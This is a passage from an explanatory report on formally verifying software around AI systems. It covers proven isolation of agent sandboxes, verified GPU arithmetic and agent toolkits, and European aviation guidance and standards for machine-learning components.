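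Alcides Fonseca says that Anthropic and Theorem have proved isolation properties of an agent sandbox built on xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Most agents run on Linux, which is much larger. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux kernel flaw, disclosed in 2026, that had let programs gain extra privileges for nearly a decade. They recommend using both a sandbox and a verified framework, since each can limit the damage if the other fails.

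Other projects aim to verify the programs that do a network's arithmetic. Fonseca reports that the company SF-Tensor is formalising PTX, the low-level language of NVIDIA's graphics processors, in Lean so that it can prove such programs correct. Such a proof could show that a fast matrix multiplication program gives the same results as a simple one. This is worth proving because an arithmetic error could corrupt all of a model's answers, though the proof would not show that those answers are right.

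Agent toolkits are another target. Boris Cherny had a model formalise one of these, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. To prove such code correct, Tolmach and Klaus would replace the model's own reading of the code with a mechanical translator based on a precise definition of the programming language. They prefer this because fixing one of the translator's rules corrects every translation that uses it.

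All these targets are conventional software, so the costs and benefits of proving them correct are much the same as for a compiler. One verified gateway or sandbox can also serve many users and protect thousands of agents, so the cost of verifying it is easier to justify than for a program that a single firm uses.

### What aviation regulators require

The main European guidance on machine learning in aircraft is a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), now in its second issue. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that team with a person (Level 2). It sets objectives for how developers manage data, training and verification, but lets them choose the methods and tools. Formal methods are therefore one possible way to meet some objectives, but a developer who can meet them by testing doesn't need a proof.

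The guidance is slowly becoming rules. In response to the European Union's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to individual fields of aviation.

Industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee formed in 2019 by SAE International, a US-based standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. *GURU* (2026), a paper from November, still describes the standard as in development.

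The draft is a process standard that governs how a company develops a learned component and shows that it is fit for use, including verification by people independent of the developers. Neither the draft nor EASA's guidance appears to require a formal proof of the network or any other part. The monitor, the switch and the backup controller are conventional software, and avionics standards already allow but do not require formal proof of such software. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes one school of engineers who would concentrate verification on these parts to certify advanced controllers that cannot meet current standards on their own.

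The standard will take longer to cover reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. EUROCAE planned a separate report on these gaps in the standard, with a target date of June 2027.
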